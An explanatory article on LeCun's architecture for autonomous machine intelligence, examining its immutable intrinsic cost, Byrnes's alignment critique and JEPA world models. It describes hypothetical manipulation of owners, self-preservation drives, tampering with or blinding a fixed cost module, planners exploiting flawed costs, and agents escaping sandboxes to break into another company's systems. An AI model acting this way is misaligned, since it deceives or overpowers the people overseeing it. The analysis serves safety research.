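# LeCun's architecture for autonomous machine intelligence: which parts are hard-wired, which are learned, and what its safety claim depends on

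## The proposal, its seven parts and the meaning of "hard-wired"

In June 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a design for a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it, predicts the results of its actions, and picks the actions with the best predicted outcome. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. His design has seven parts. He describes one of them, which scores how badly off the agent is, as immutable, and he has since argued that agents with immutable objectives of this kind would be safe by construction.

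The document is a position paper and reports no experiments. LeCun writes that other authors had already formulated almost all of its ideas, claims priority for none of them, and offers a way to assemble them into a whole. Near the end he lists the contributions that are "perhaps" original, none of which concerns safety: the overall architecture, a layered world model called H-JEPA, a family of methods for training it, and a way to plan with it under uncertainty.

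Much of the design was also unfinished. Four months earlier, Meta AI's public outline, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), listed several open questions, including how to train the critic and how to build and train the configurator (two of the seven parts). The June paper gave a way to train the critic but left the configurator open. Researchers have since built other parts of the design. According to the Italian article *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. On 5 October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues presented a layered version that plans further ahead. Both results concern perception, prediction and planning,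 and neither tests an immutable cost term.

### The problem and the borrowed ideas

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but LeCun observed in 2022 that machine-learning systems still fell short of human reliability after enormous amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials. He argues that the teenager already has a world model, an internal picture of how things behave, and so knows without trying it that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. A system that learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties, may need thousands of trials to learn this. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn largely by observation. He also wants them to reason and plan with methods that fit the way neural networks learn, at several levels of detail, from "catch the train" down to individual muscle movements.

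The agent is designed to keep a single number low, which LeCun calls the energy or the cost. He describes it as the agent's level of discomfort, which is high for pain or danger and low or even negative for pleasure.

The gradient of the cost gives, for each quantity the agent could adjust, the rate at which the cost would rise or fall if that quantity changed a little. The agent can use it to find changes that lower the cost. If raising a robot's arm slightly would cut the cost a lot, while slowing the arm would hardly matter, the gradient has a large entry for height and a small one for speed, and the robot does best to raise the arm. A function is differentiable when it is smooth enough for these rates to exist. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so that gradients can be passed backwards from the cost, through the prediction being scored, to the action that led to the prediction.

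An agent cannot run such a backward pass through the physical world. Without a world model, it could estimate the gradient only by trying many slightly different actions in the world and comparing the results, which LeCun calls "slow and potentially dangerous". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from the environment, and the agent does not know the formula behind it. LeCun instead puts the formula inside the agent, which can then use it to score outcomes that have not happened.

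Planning with predictions is an old engineering technique, and control engineers have used forward models since the 1950s. In model-predictive control, a controller predicts several steps ahead under a candidate sequence of actions and adjusts the sequence until its predicted cost is low. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and replans. This limits the damage from a bad prediction, since the controller never commits to the later steps of a plan. According to the summer-school lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), the key difference in LeCun's scheme is that the agent learns its predictive model.

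Most of this learning is self-supervised. The designers hide part of the data, such as the next second of a video, and train the system to predict it from the visible part. The hidden part serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Dawid and LeCun estimate that this method provides millions of bits of information per sample, compared with 10 to 10,000 for learning from human labels. Learning from rewards, they estimate, provides a few bits for some samples. LeCun's variant of self-supervised learning predicts an abstract description of the hidden part and ignores most of the pixels.

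### The seven parts and one pass through them

Meta AI counted six modules, because the outline treated the cost as one. The count reaches seven when the two halves of the cost stand separately:

- The configurator takes input from all the other parts and sets them up for the task at hand.
- Perception turns sensor signals into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the current state of the world.
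- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.
- The intrinsic cost is a fixed formula that takes a state, real or predicted, and returns the agent's immediate discomfort.
- The trainable critic takes the same state and estimates the discomfort still to come, and it can also stand for a subgoal.
- The short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states together with their costs.
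- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen action to the motors.

Before a task begins, the configurator adjusts perception, the world model, the cost and the actor to it. A camera image x then arrives, and perception encodes it as a state, s[0]. In the planning mode, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model works out where they lead, one step at a time, and each prediction serves as the starting point for the next:

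s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores every predicted state and adds the scores into a total for the whole plan:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Here T is the last step in the plan. The actor now uses the gradient to change the sequence so that the total cost falls. Prediction, scoring and adjustment repeat until the actor has settled on a sequence with a low total. The actor sends the first action to the motors only after this loop ends. The memory stores the states and their costs, and perception takes in the next image.

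When actions are discrete or the cost changes abruptly, gradients are of little help and the actor has to use another search method, but the flow of information stays the same. In Mode-1, which is faster, a learned policy chooses an action directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost.

### Three questions inside one word

LeCun calls the intrinsic cost "hard-wired (immutable, non trainable)", though the same paper opens with the hope of machines that follow intrinsic objectives rather than "hard-wired programs". These statements are compatible because LeCun wants designers to write the objective and leave the behaviour to the agent. His reason is that preset behaviour can fail when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. The term "hard-wired" also conflates three separate questions.

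If "hard-wired" means that the designers chose the structure, then all seven parts are hard-wired. The designers decide that there will be a world model, what its inputs and outputs are, and that the cost will be a sum of terms. In this sense even a network with a billion learned parameters is hard-wired, so the word doesn't distinguish the intrinsic cost from the other parts.

Training changes the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a module, in perception, the world model, the critic and the actor's policy. LeCun exempts the intrinsic cost from training to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The memory's contents change at every step, but through storage rather than training. The paper does not settle whether training changes the configurator's parameters, since LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

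In LeCun's design, the configurator adjusts other parts of the agent to each task while the agent runs, including the cost module. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator can set the weights. The intrinsic cost can therefore favor different behavior on different tasks, even though training never changes it.

A household thermostat has the same combination of properties. The manufacturer chose the mechanism and the device learns nothing, but anyone who walks past can turn the dial. The thermostat is correctly called hard-wired, but a parent can't conclude from this that the nursery will be warm.

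Even LeCun's own descriptions blur the two halves of the cost function. The 2022 paper says the design differs from classical optimal control because the agent learns both its world model and its cost function. Dawid and LeCun say it differs from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known. Each description fits one half of the cost, since designers write the intrinsic cost and the agent learns the critic. A safety argument that refers to "the objective" without saying which half it means can make the sum of the two seem fixed when only the intrinsic cost is.

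A part is hard-wired if designers set it and learning never changes it, learned if training adjusts its parameters, and configurable if the configurator can alter its function while the agent runs. The world model is both learned and configurable. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired but also configurable, because the configurator can change its weights.

### The safety claim

An agent of this design acts by searching for plans with a low predicted cost. Designers can build "guardrail" objectives into that cost, and neither training nor the agent's current task can remove them. The safety claim is that the agent is safe by construction, regardless of what it has learned or what task it receives, because it can choose only plans that satisfy the guardrails.

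LeCun makes the claim. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build systems around world models, the Observer reported in June 2026. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, the company says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan while remaining controllable and safe.

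LeCun also treated safety as a matter of design when he commented on the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain such agents), and called the incidents "totally preventable". He told her the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He was speaking of other companies' systems, but the remark is also relevant to his own proposal. An agent that does exactly what its objective specifies is only as safe as that objective, so in LeCun's architecture the cost has to cover the relevant harms, continue to constrain the agent while it runs, and receive accurate predictions of what is about to happen.

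### A robot with a hot pan

In an invented example, a kitchen robot has to carry a hot pan to the table while a child stands beside the direct route. The robot's cost has three terms. Two belong to the intrinsic cost and measure battery use and closeness to a person. The third belongs to the critic and represents the subgoal of getting the pan to the table soon. The actor has come up with a short plan, A, that passes the child and a long plan, B, that goes round the other side of the kitchen.

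| Term | Belongs to | Plan A (short) | Plan B (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Intrinsic cost | 2 | 4 |
| Closeness to a person | Intrinsic cost | 6 | 0 |
| "Pan on the table soon" | Critic | 1 | 3 |
| Total, with all weights at 1 | | 9 | 7 |

Each figure is the term's total over the whole plan. The configurator multiplies each term by a weight before the cost module adds them up, and in this base case all the weights are 1. Plan A's total cost is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 and plan B's is 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, so the robot chooses plan B.

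Plan A, the short route, loses by 2 points, entirely because of the term for closeness to the child. Battery use and the subgoal each favour plan A by 2 points, but the closeness term adds 6 to its total. The sum gives plan A a higher total but doesn't forbid it. All of these figures score predictions, since the robot compares the two totals before the pan leaves the stove.

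## The intrinsic cost: the one part called immutable

The three costs in the kitchen example follow a general formula. In LeCun's paper, the cost of a state s is its intrinsic cost plus the critic's output for it, and each half is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u1·IC1(s) + u2·IC2(s) + … + uk·ICk(s)

TC(s) = v1·TC1(s) + v2·TC2(s) + … + vl·TCl(s)

Each cost function takes the state and returns one number. Training adjusts the trainable terms, TC1 to TCl, but never the intrinsic terms, IC1 to ICk. The configurator sets the weights u and v on these terms. Anything that no term measures has no effect on the total cost.

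### The drives LeCun suggests

LeCun thinks of each term of the intrinsic cost as a drive. In two short passages, he suggests drives for self-protection, learning and getting along with people.

| Drive | What the term would respond to |
|---|---|
| Pain and instinctive fear | Too much force on the body; electrical, chemical or thermal danger; holding a dangerous tool |
| Hunger | Low energy reserves; excessive power consumption |
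| Standing up | An upright posture, so that a legged robot learns to walk |
| Agency | Actions that have a visible effect on the world |
| Curiosity | Situations the agent has not met before |
| Human company | Contact with people, and praise from them |
| Empathy | Joy in nearby people (low cost) or pain in them (high cost) |

Curiosity also helps train the world model, because an agent that seeks out new situations collects better training data.

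Most of these terms protect the robot or help it learn. The two that concern people measure contact and feelings, but not danger. A robot with the empathy term would register a child's burn from a hot pan when the child cried, or earlier if its world model predicted the crying, but it would have no term for the danger of a hot pan within the child's reach.

### Why an objective, and why a fixed one

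LeCun lists four ways to specify how an agent behaves. Designers can program each behaviour and the conditions that trigger it. They can write an objective and let the agent search for actions that satisfy it. They can train the agent to copy an expert's actions. They can also have it watch experts and infer the objective those experts seem to follow. The intrinsic cost is an objective written by designers, while an objective inferred from experts becomes part of the critic.

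LeCun argues that writing an objective is much simpler than programming, because the designer doesn't have to work out the behaviour. A programmer who wanted to keep the kitchen robot away from people would need rules for a child on the left, a child on the right, two children, and a child who moves. With an objective, one function that measures how close the robot is to people covers all these cases, and the planner finds a route around them. An objective is also more robust, since the planner can find another route if a chair blocks plan B. LeCun adds that the designer builds in fewer assumptions, and that such assumptions are likely to be brittle.

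This shows that an objective takes less work, but a short objective can still be wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* surveyed reinforcement learning research on driving from leading venues and applied eight simple sanity checks to the published reward functions. It found flaws in nearly all of them. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same checks apply to costs.

LeCun justifies immutability in one sentence. He wants to prevent a collapse of behaviour as well as the drift towards bad behaviour, and he closes the intrinsic cost to both learning and "external modifications". He doesn't describe the collapse, but it could happen if training could adjust the function that measures discomfort in order to make discomfort low. The easiest solution would be a function that returns zero for everything, and the agent would then have no reason to avoid fire or to do anything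 else. Freezing the function prevents this, but it also preserves any mistake in the function, and a strict ban on external modifications would stop even the designers from correcting it.

### Three ways to build a term

The paper names these drives without giving a formula or code for any of them. Engineers could build each one from a sensor threshold, a hand-written function of the state, or a trained classifier.

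A battery term with a sensor threshold could return 0 while the charge is above 20% and 1 when it is below. Anyone can read this rule in one line. However, the cost is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the actor toward a lower cost. A designer can fix this by making the cost rise with every percentage point below 20. Planning also requires the future charge, which no sensor can measure, so the world model has to predict it.

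One term in a hand-written cost function could be max(0, 1 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the robot's body to the nearest person. This term is zero beyond one metre and rises to 1 at contact. The designer writes the whole formula, but computing it still requires a value for d, and the state in LeCun's design is a learned list of numbers, none of which has to be a distance.

Neither method works for some conditions. For example, nobody has a formula for detecting from a camera image that a person is in pain. Engineers can instead train a network on images that people have labeled, then freeze it permanently. The frozen network meets LeCun's definition of immutable, since no later learning changes it. Its errors also become permanent. The designers chose the examples, the labels and the network's structure, but training set the parameters that determine what counts as pain. Nobody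 can check those parameters line by line, as they could the battery rule.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, trained a safety term for a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels automatically, marking a moment unsafe if the wax region in its image was brighter than a set level. They trained a classifier to recover this label from the world model's internal state, and a controller to step in and lift the pan when it predicted overheating. In 20 trials, the version with both an infrared and an ordinary camera always lifted the pan in time, while the version with only an ordinary camera failed 85% of the time.

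Both versions defined "too hot" by the same simple threshold, but the classifier had to recover that threshold from different data in each. An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the problem. In a separate check, a simple classifier that used only the ordinary camera's features was right 87% of the time. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, its score fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

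### A low cost for a dangerous plan

Suppose the kitchen robot's closeness term is the hand-written function above, which measures the distance from the robot's body to a person and contains nothing about heat. The actor now finds plan C, in which the robot stops just over a metre from the child, stretches out its arm and puts the hot pan on the near corner of the table, where the child can reach it.

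| Term | Plan A (short) | Plan B (long) | Plan C (near corner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Closeness to a person | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pan on the table soon" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total, with all weights at 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Plan C wins easily, although no module has malfunctioned. The world model correctly predicted where the pan would end up, and the actor chose the plan with the lowest total. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, separates prediction from evaluation to distinguish incorrect forecasts from unsafe choices. Plan C is an unsafe choice based on a correct forecast, so a better world model would not help and might let the robot carry out the plan more reliably.

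Designers who foresaw this could add a term that adds 8 points to a plan's cost for leaving a hot object within a person's reach. Plan C would then have a cost of 10, and plan B, which puts the pan at the far end of the table, would again have the lowest cost, at 7. They would also need terms for knives, trailing cables and the bleach under the sink. Each term is easy to add once somebody has thought of it. But the planner may compare thousands of plans that the designers never imagined, and a plan whose harm no term measures has an advantage, because the harm adds nothing to its cost. One broad term for "do not hurt anyone" would cover all of these cases if somebody knew how to write it.

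### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what code belongs in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI acceptable motives, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such an AI would work. He objects that LeCun never specifies this code, and that the drives LeCun does mention would make a capable agent dangerous.

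He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. Staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing people from changing its aims would help an agent achieve almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A robot with a hunger term might work out that its owners could decide not to recharge it. It could lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them, or by arranging to recharge itself without asking. A pain term would give it a similar reason to gain control over people who might hurt it, and a curiosity term over people who might leave it with nothing new to do.

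Byrnes sees two problems with deleting these three terms. The agent may need curiosity to work at all, and useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He also considers the argument that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make excellent colleagues, so humans need only treat their machines well. He answers that people also have motives for kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath feels hunger and pain too, but treating him kindly doesn't make him kind, and he may cooperate only while it suits him.

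The agent's safety therefore depends heavily on the social drives, which LeCun describes in only a few phrases. Byrnes tries to turn them into a working module, though he allows that LeCun may have meant something else. In his version, human raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are feeling joy, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the scores into a weighted average, with a negative weight for pain, and train a network to predict the average for any frame. They then freeze this "Prosociality Score Model" and install it in the intrinsic cost.

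The network might give the highest score to a room full of people strapped into beds on heroin drips, who keep thanking the robot for the drug. Byrnes told a commenter that this example stood for a near-infinite number of odd cases in which the score would be wrong. He does not predict this particular outcome.

The agent is also likely to run into such cases, because it searches for situations with the lowest cost, and a frozen network is least reliable on inputs unlike its training examples. Where the network wrongly returns a low cost, the search will tend to find the error. In another of Byrnes's examples, the robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost and begins to make its own. It then discovers that certain changes to the image texture lower the cost enormously, though they have nothing to do with happiness. Engineers call such inputs adversarial examples. Usually an attacker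 has to look for them, but here the agent's own planner does. Byrnes argues that the critic has a similar weakness, since it must evaluate plans unlike anything it has learned from.

A penalty for unfamiliar plans might keep the search close to the training examples. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the most obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

Byrnes also anticipates the defence that LeCun wrote a vision paper in which every module is only a sketch. He answers that nobody would accept "details to follow" on whether a newly engineered intelligent species would care about humans. Researchers who leave this question until last could end up knowing how to build capable, callous agents but not friendly ones. Byrnes accepts human kindness as decent evidence that a solution exists, but not as proof, because kindness may also depend on growing up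 in a human body, among other people and at human speed.

### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost reads the internal states of perception and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the score harder to fool, but thought it would make labelling harder, because people would have to label states that partly record how the AI is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label could depend on which of these facts the AI is considering. Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested that separate networks could translate the states into readable text.

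Peter McCluskey proposed starting with a network trained to predict text and video, and asking it how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that nobody can ask questions of a network that only predicts the next frame. Another commenter noted that engineers can train a classifier on the network's internal features, but Byrnes had already assumed they would use standard methods like this, which would still leave them with human labels and a frozen score.

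Another reader doubted that immutability would protect much. An agent with physical access to its own hardware could wrap the fixed module in a second module that changes its output. The agent could also control the module's inputs by arranging never to see the harm it causes. The module would then return a low cost, even though it was unchanged.

One suggestion was to replace "joy in nearby humans" with a prediction of how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and free from manipulation. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's wording is easy to improve on, but said he knew of no proposal, including his own, that gave strong reason to expect a safe agent.

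The longest reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023), suggests adding an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much of each plan's cost comes from social terms and how much from self-interested ones, such as power and resources. The expected balance depends on the level of planning. When a robot opens a cupboard to find a knife, efficiency should dominate, but its plan for the whole day should depend mostly on whether people will be content by the end. If self-interest plays an unusually large part in a plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level, or prompts the configurator to adjust the actor.

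Leventov admits that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it. He adds that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change the "immutable" intrinsic cost. A more basic problem is that the controller can only compare the contributions of terms that already exist. If the social score is wrong in the way Byrnes describes, the heroin plan would get a high social score and the controller would not step in.

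Leventov also proposes adding parts to the critic that are trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science, game theory and other disciplines. He concedes that people disagree about those standards. Byrnes replied that he would still have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered.

Leventov treats an "immutable" module as one that learns very slowly, because engineers revise it between versions of the AI. On this reading, designers can correct a bad term in the intrinsic cost, but the promise of immutability is weaker. It covers only the lifetime of one version, and its value depends on how engineers revise the module.

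Byrnes's central point holds up well, since neither LeCun's paper nor these replies contain a term for kindness that an engineer could implement. His prediction that a hungry robot would manipulate its owners also assumes that the robot can reason about what people might decide. The parking and cooking robots in the experiments described here are far from able to do that. Two and a half years later, Byrnes (2025) was still asking for the missing research in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which names LeCun among the few who, like him, expect AI to return to agents of this general kind. In a companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a suitable function exists, and claims some progress towards finding it but no full answer.

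### What published planners contain

Most planners built around JEPA world models have no drives. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the standard method as minimising the distance between the predicted state and a given goal, both expressed as lists of numbers. V-JEPA 2's robot version works the same way. This distance is a cost like the subgoal "pan on the table", and it has no term for energy or for the child.

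Even this single term can be wrong. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) kept the world model fixed and changed only the cost. With the usual distance as the cost, success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. That distance levelled off for faraway goals and could rank them in the wrong order. With a learned cost that estimated how long the goal would take to reach, success was 98% for both sets of goals. The best cost also depended on the world model. On a second, less accurate model, the learned cost reached only 34%, while a simple distance between estimated positions reached 70%.

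Some planners do include safety. *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-wrote, adds a large penalty to the cost whenever a predicted state falls outside a set marked safe, for instance at the edge of a cliff. *OpenNWM* (2026) combines similarity to the goal with a term for navigation constraints, including the safety of predicted states. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses trained risk predictors rather than distance alone, and adds a separate safety check that involves no learning.

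In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) compared a trained safety term with hand-written rules in simulated vehicles that parked in tight spaces using LeWorldModel, a world model LeCun co-developed. They froze the world model and trained a second network to predict the clearance to the nearest obstacle. Any plan with negative predicted clearance received a large penalty. An episode counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, for a tractor with a trailer, jackknifed. Despite the penalty, 36.5% of car episodes and 41.7% of tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe, as were 12.5% of episodes in a photorealistic car park.

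In their own system, the researchers wrote the constraints by hand in terms of physical positions and angles. A trained network converts the world model's predictions into physical motion, and the planner allows a margin for that network's typical errors. The planner keeps only the steps of a plan from which the vehicle could still stop safely. The researchers saw no violations in 288 episodes, and the vehicles parked successfully in 82% to 99% of them, depending on the setting. When the researchers removed the margin, unsafe episodes returned in two of the three settings.

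The penalty version's failures fit part of Byrnes's argument. The team attributes them to errors in the predicted motion and in the clearance network, and to the fact that a finite penalty can't guarantee that a constraint holds. Near an obstacle, an overoptimistic prediction can make a dangerous manoeuvre look acceptable. The results don't show how much of the harm came from the planner's search favouring plans with such errors, and the successful system differed from the penalty version in several ways.

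The parking constraints come closest to LeCun's immutable terms, since designers wrote them by hand and training never changes them. But they apply only to parking, and they rely on a trained network to locate obstacles. None of these planners has a safety term that its developers present as permanent across tasks. Bar and colleagues instead advertise that users can add new constraints at planning time without retraining the model.

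## Perception and the JEPA world model: the learned state that the fixed cost reads

The hand-written parking constraints depended on a trained network to locate the obstacles. Every term of the intrinsic cost likewise depends on two learned modules, perception and the world model, which produce the state s that the term scores. LeCun proposes to build the world model as a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, a network that learns to predict a representation of its input rather than the input itself. He considers it essentially impossible to predict every pixel of a future video, so a JEPA can leave out details such as carpet textures and moving leaves.

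### One prediction, step by step

Suppose x is a clip from the kitchen robot's camera and y is the clip that follows a second later. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and a second encoder turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x and, in a robot, the action.

Some of the future is not in x. A child at the edge of the picture may step forward or back, and nothing in the first clip settles which. The predictor therefore takes one more input, a latent variable z, which stands for whatever it would need to know about y but can't work out from x. The error of the prediction is

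E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

F(x, y) = the smallest value of E(x, y, z) over all z

where D measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. LeCun calls this error an energy, the same word he uses for the agent's discomfort. Here it measures only how badly y fits x, and a disaster that follows naturally from x has a low energy.

Suppose the representation is a single number, the child's distance in metres from the robot's route. The predictor gives 0.2 for z = 0 (the child steps forward) and 2.2 for z = 1 (the child steps back). If the second clip shows the child at 0.3 metres, the squared errors are 0.01 and 3.61. The energy is the smaller of the two, 0.01, so the clip is a plausible continuation. A clip with the child at 1.2 metres fits badly because its energy is 1 for either value of z.

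During planning, y has not happened yet, so the agent can't find z this way. LeCun suggests drawing several values of z, predicting a future for each, and choosing actions whose cost is low on average, or both low on average and similar across the futures. If z has k possible values at each step, a plan of t steps has k^t possible futures, so the agent can predict only some of them.

A simpler model leaves z out and makes one prediction. If both of the child's moves are equally likely, the single guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average distance, 1.2 metres, which matches neither move. At that distance the hand-written closeness term from the previous section, max(0, 1 − d), returns 0, so the robot would register no danger on a route with an even chance of bringing it within 20 centimetres of the child. Calculated separately for the two possible futures, the term would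 return 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.4.

### Collapse, and how training prevents it

A JEPA that only had to minimise its prediction error could do so without learning anything. If both encoders returned the same list of numbers whatever the input, every prediction would be perfect. Researchers call this collapse. A cost term applied to a collapsed state would return the same value whether the child was beside the stove or in the garden.

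LeCun gives four criteria for training:

1. s_x should carry as much information about x as possible.
2. s_y should carry as much information about y as possible.
3. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x.
4. z should carry as little information as possible.

The first two rule out constant outputs. They also conflict with the third, because a representation is easier to predict when it leaves information out. The fourth stops the predictor from relying on z alone. If z were as long as s_y, the predictor could ignore s_x and copy z to its output, and every possible future would then have an energy of zero. Designers can prevent this by making z short, sparse, noisy or limited to a few values.

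Contrastive methods, an older approach, train the network to give high energy to mismatched pairs of clips. LeCun expects these methods to scale badly, since the number of mismatched pairs may have to grow exponentially with the length of the representation. In 2022 he favoured VICReg, which needs no mismatched pairs. An extra network expands each representation into a longer list of numbers, and the loss function is computed over a batch of these lists. It penalises any component whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a threshold, so no component can be constant. It also pushes the covariance between each pair of components towards zero, so they can't all carry the same information.

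Other JEPAs relied on training tricks, such as blocking gradients from one of the encoders or making one encoder a slow-moving average of the other. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares this work to a game of Whac-A-Mole. It distinguishes complete collapse, where nearly all inputs get the same representation, from dimensional collapse, where representations still vary but only along a few directions. Dimensional collapse is more dangerous for a safety term because a state could still describe the pan and the table very well after losing the only direction that recorded where the child was.

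Balestriero and LeCun replace the tricks with one statistical requirement. Over many inputs, the representations should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Their regulariser, SIGReg, takes a batch of representations and projects them onto a random direction, which leaves one number for each. It compares these numbers with a standard bell curve, and repeats the comparison for many directions:

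T = ∫ w(t) · |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

φ is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, a description of their distribution by frequency. The second expression is the same description for the bell curve, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the match were perfect in every possible direction, the whole cloud would be Gaussian.

Balestriero and LeCun chose a round cloud because designers don't know in advance what a representation will be used for. If it varies widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, some task will depend on the flat direction, and a simple readout for that task will be less accurate. A safety term is one such readout, and designers may think of it long after training the encoder, so an even spread is attractive for safety as well. In tests on more than 60 network designs, the method trained stably with a single weight to tune, and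 Balestriero and LeCun say it eliminates collapse by construction.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute this. They built batches of 256 representations, each 64 numbers long, that varied in only 48 directions, and adjusted them to score well on SIGReg. The test accepted every batch, and it still accepted 90% when they allowed only 32 directions. A random direction cuts across all 64 dimensions, so losing 16 of them barely changes the spread along it. The spread varies between directions by about 0.010 according to their formula, but chance alone produces a variation of about 0.008 in a batch of 256. Testing more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 lowers the chance variation to 0.002, and the test then rejects the collapsed batches.

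Das and Chaudhari built these batches to fool the test, so they don't prove that training would produce such batches. But in real LeJEPA encoders, they also found that the effective number of dimensions stayed far below the full number throughout training. They studied image encoders rather than world models. Even so, "by construction" applies to an exactly Gaussian cloud, while training only approximates one, and the regulariser may not detect the remaining differences.

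### LeWorldModel

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, applied SIGReg to a world model that takes actions into account. The encoder turns each camera frame into 192 numbers. The predictor takes the latest states and an action and returns the next state. It has no latent variable z, so it makes one prediction for each action. The team trained both networks together with a loss of two terms:

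L = ‖predicted s[t+1] − actual s[t+1]‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg

The closest earlier model, PLDM, used seven loss terms derived from VICReg, with six weights to tune. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It learned from recorded images and actions, without rewards or task labels.

The team tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. In Push-T the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target pose, in OGBench-Cube a robot arm moves a cube, and in Two-Room the agent finds its way from one room to another. LeWorldModel beat PLDM by 18% on Push-T. It also beat DINO-WM, which relies on a large image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, on Push-T and Reacher. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better in Two-Room, the simplest of the four. The researchers suspect that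 an environment with so little variety can't produce states that spread equally in all 192 dimensions. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

They then froze the model and trained small networks, called probes, to recover physical quantities from the state. On Push-T, a weighted sum of the state's 192 numbers recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 to the true value, the agent's position with 0.974 and the block's angle with 0.902. A non-linear probe reached at least 0.990 on all three. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a closeness term by hand, because the distance d it needs may be recoverable from the state even though nobody trained the model to encode it. But the researchers chose which quantities to look for and had the true values to train the probes on. When they converted predicted states back into pictures of the cube task, the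 pictures kept the overall layout but lost finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper, and an error of that kind can cause harm when a robot is carrying a full pan.

They also measured surprise, the gap between the predicted next state and the observed one. When an object jumped to a random place, surprise rose sharply in all three environments tested. When an object suddenly changed colour, surprise rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant. That is reasonable for a model of pushing and moving, but in a kitchen a colour change may be the only visible sign that a hotplate is on.

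### What designers still fix

Nobody writes the meaning of the 192 numbers, but designers settle a good deal before training starts.

| Choice | In LeWorldModel |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera images only |
| Size of the state | 192 numbers |
| Networks | Two transformers, one as encoder and one as predictor |
| Loss | Squared prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg |
| Data | Recorded images and actions from each environment |

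Training sets the 15 million parameters within these limits. In LeCun's full design, the configurator could also alter both modules while the agent runs, but LeWorldModel has no configurator.

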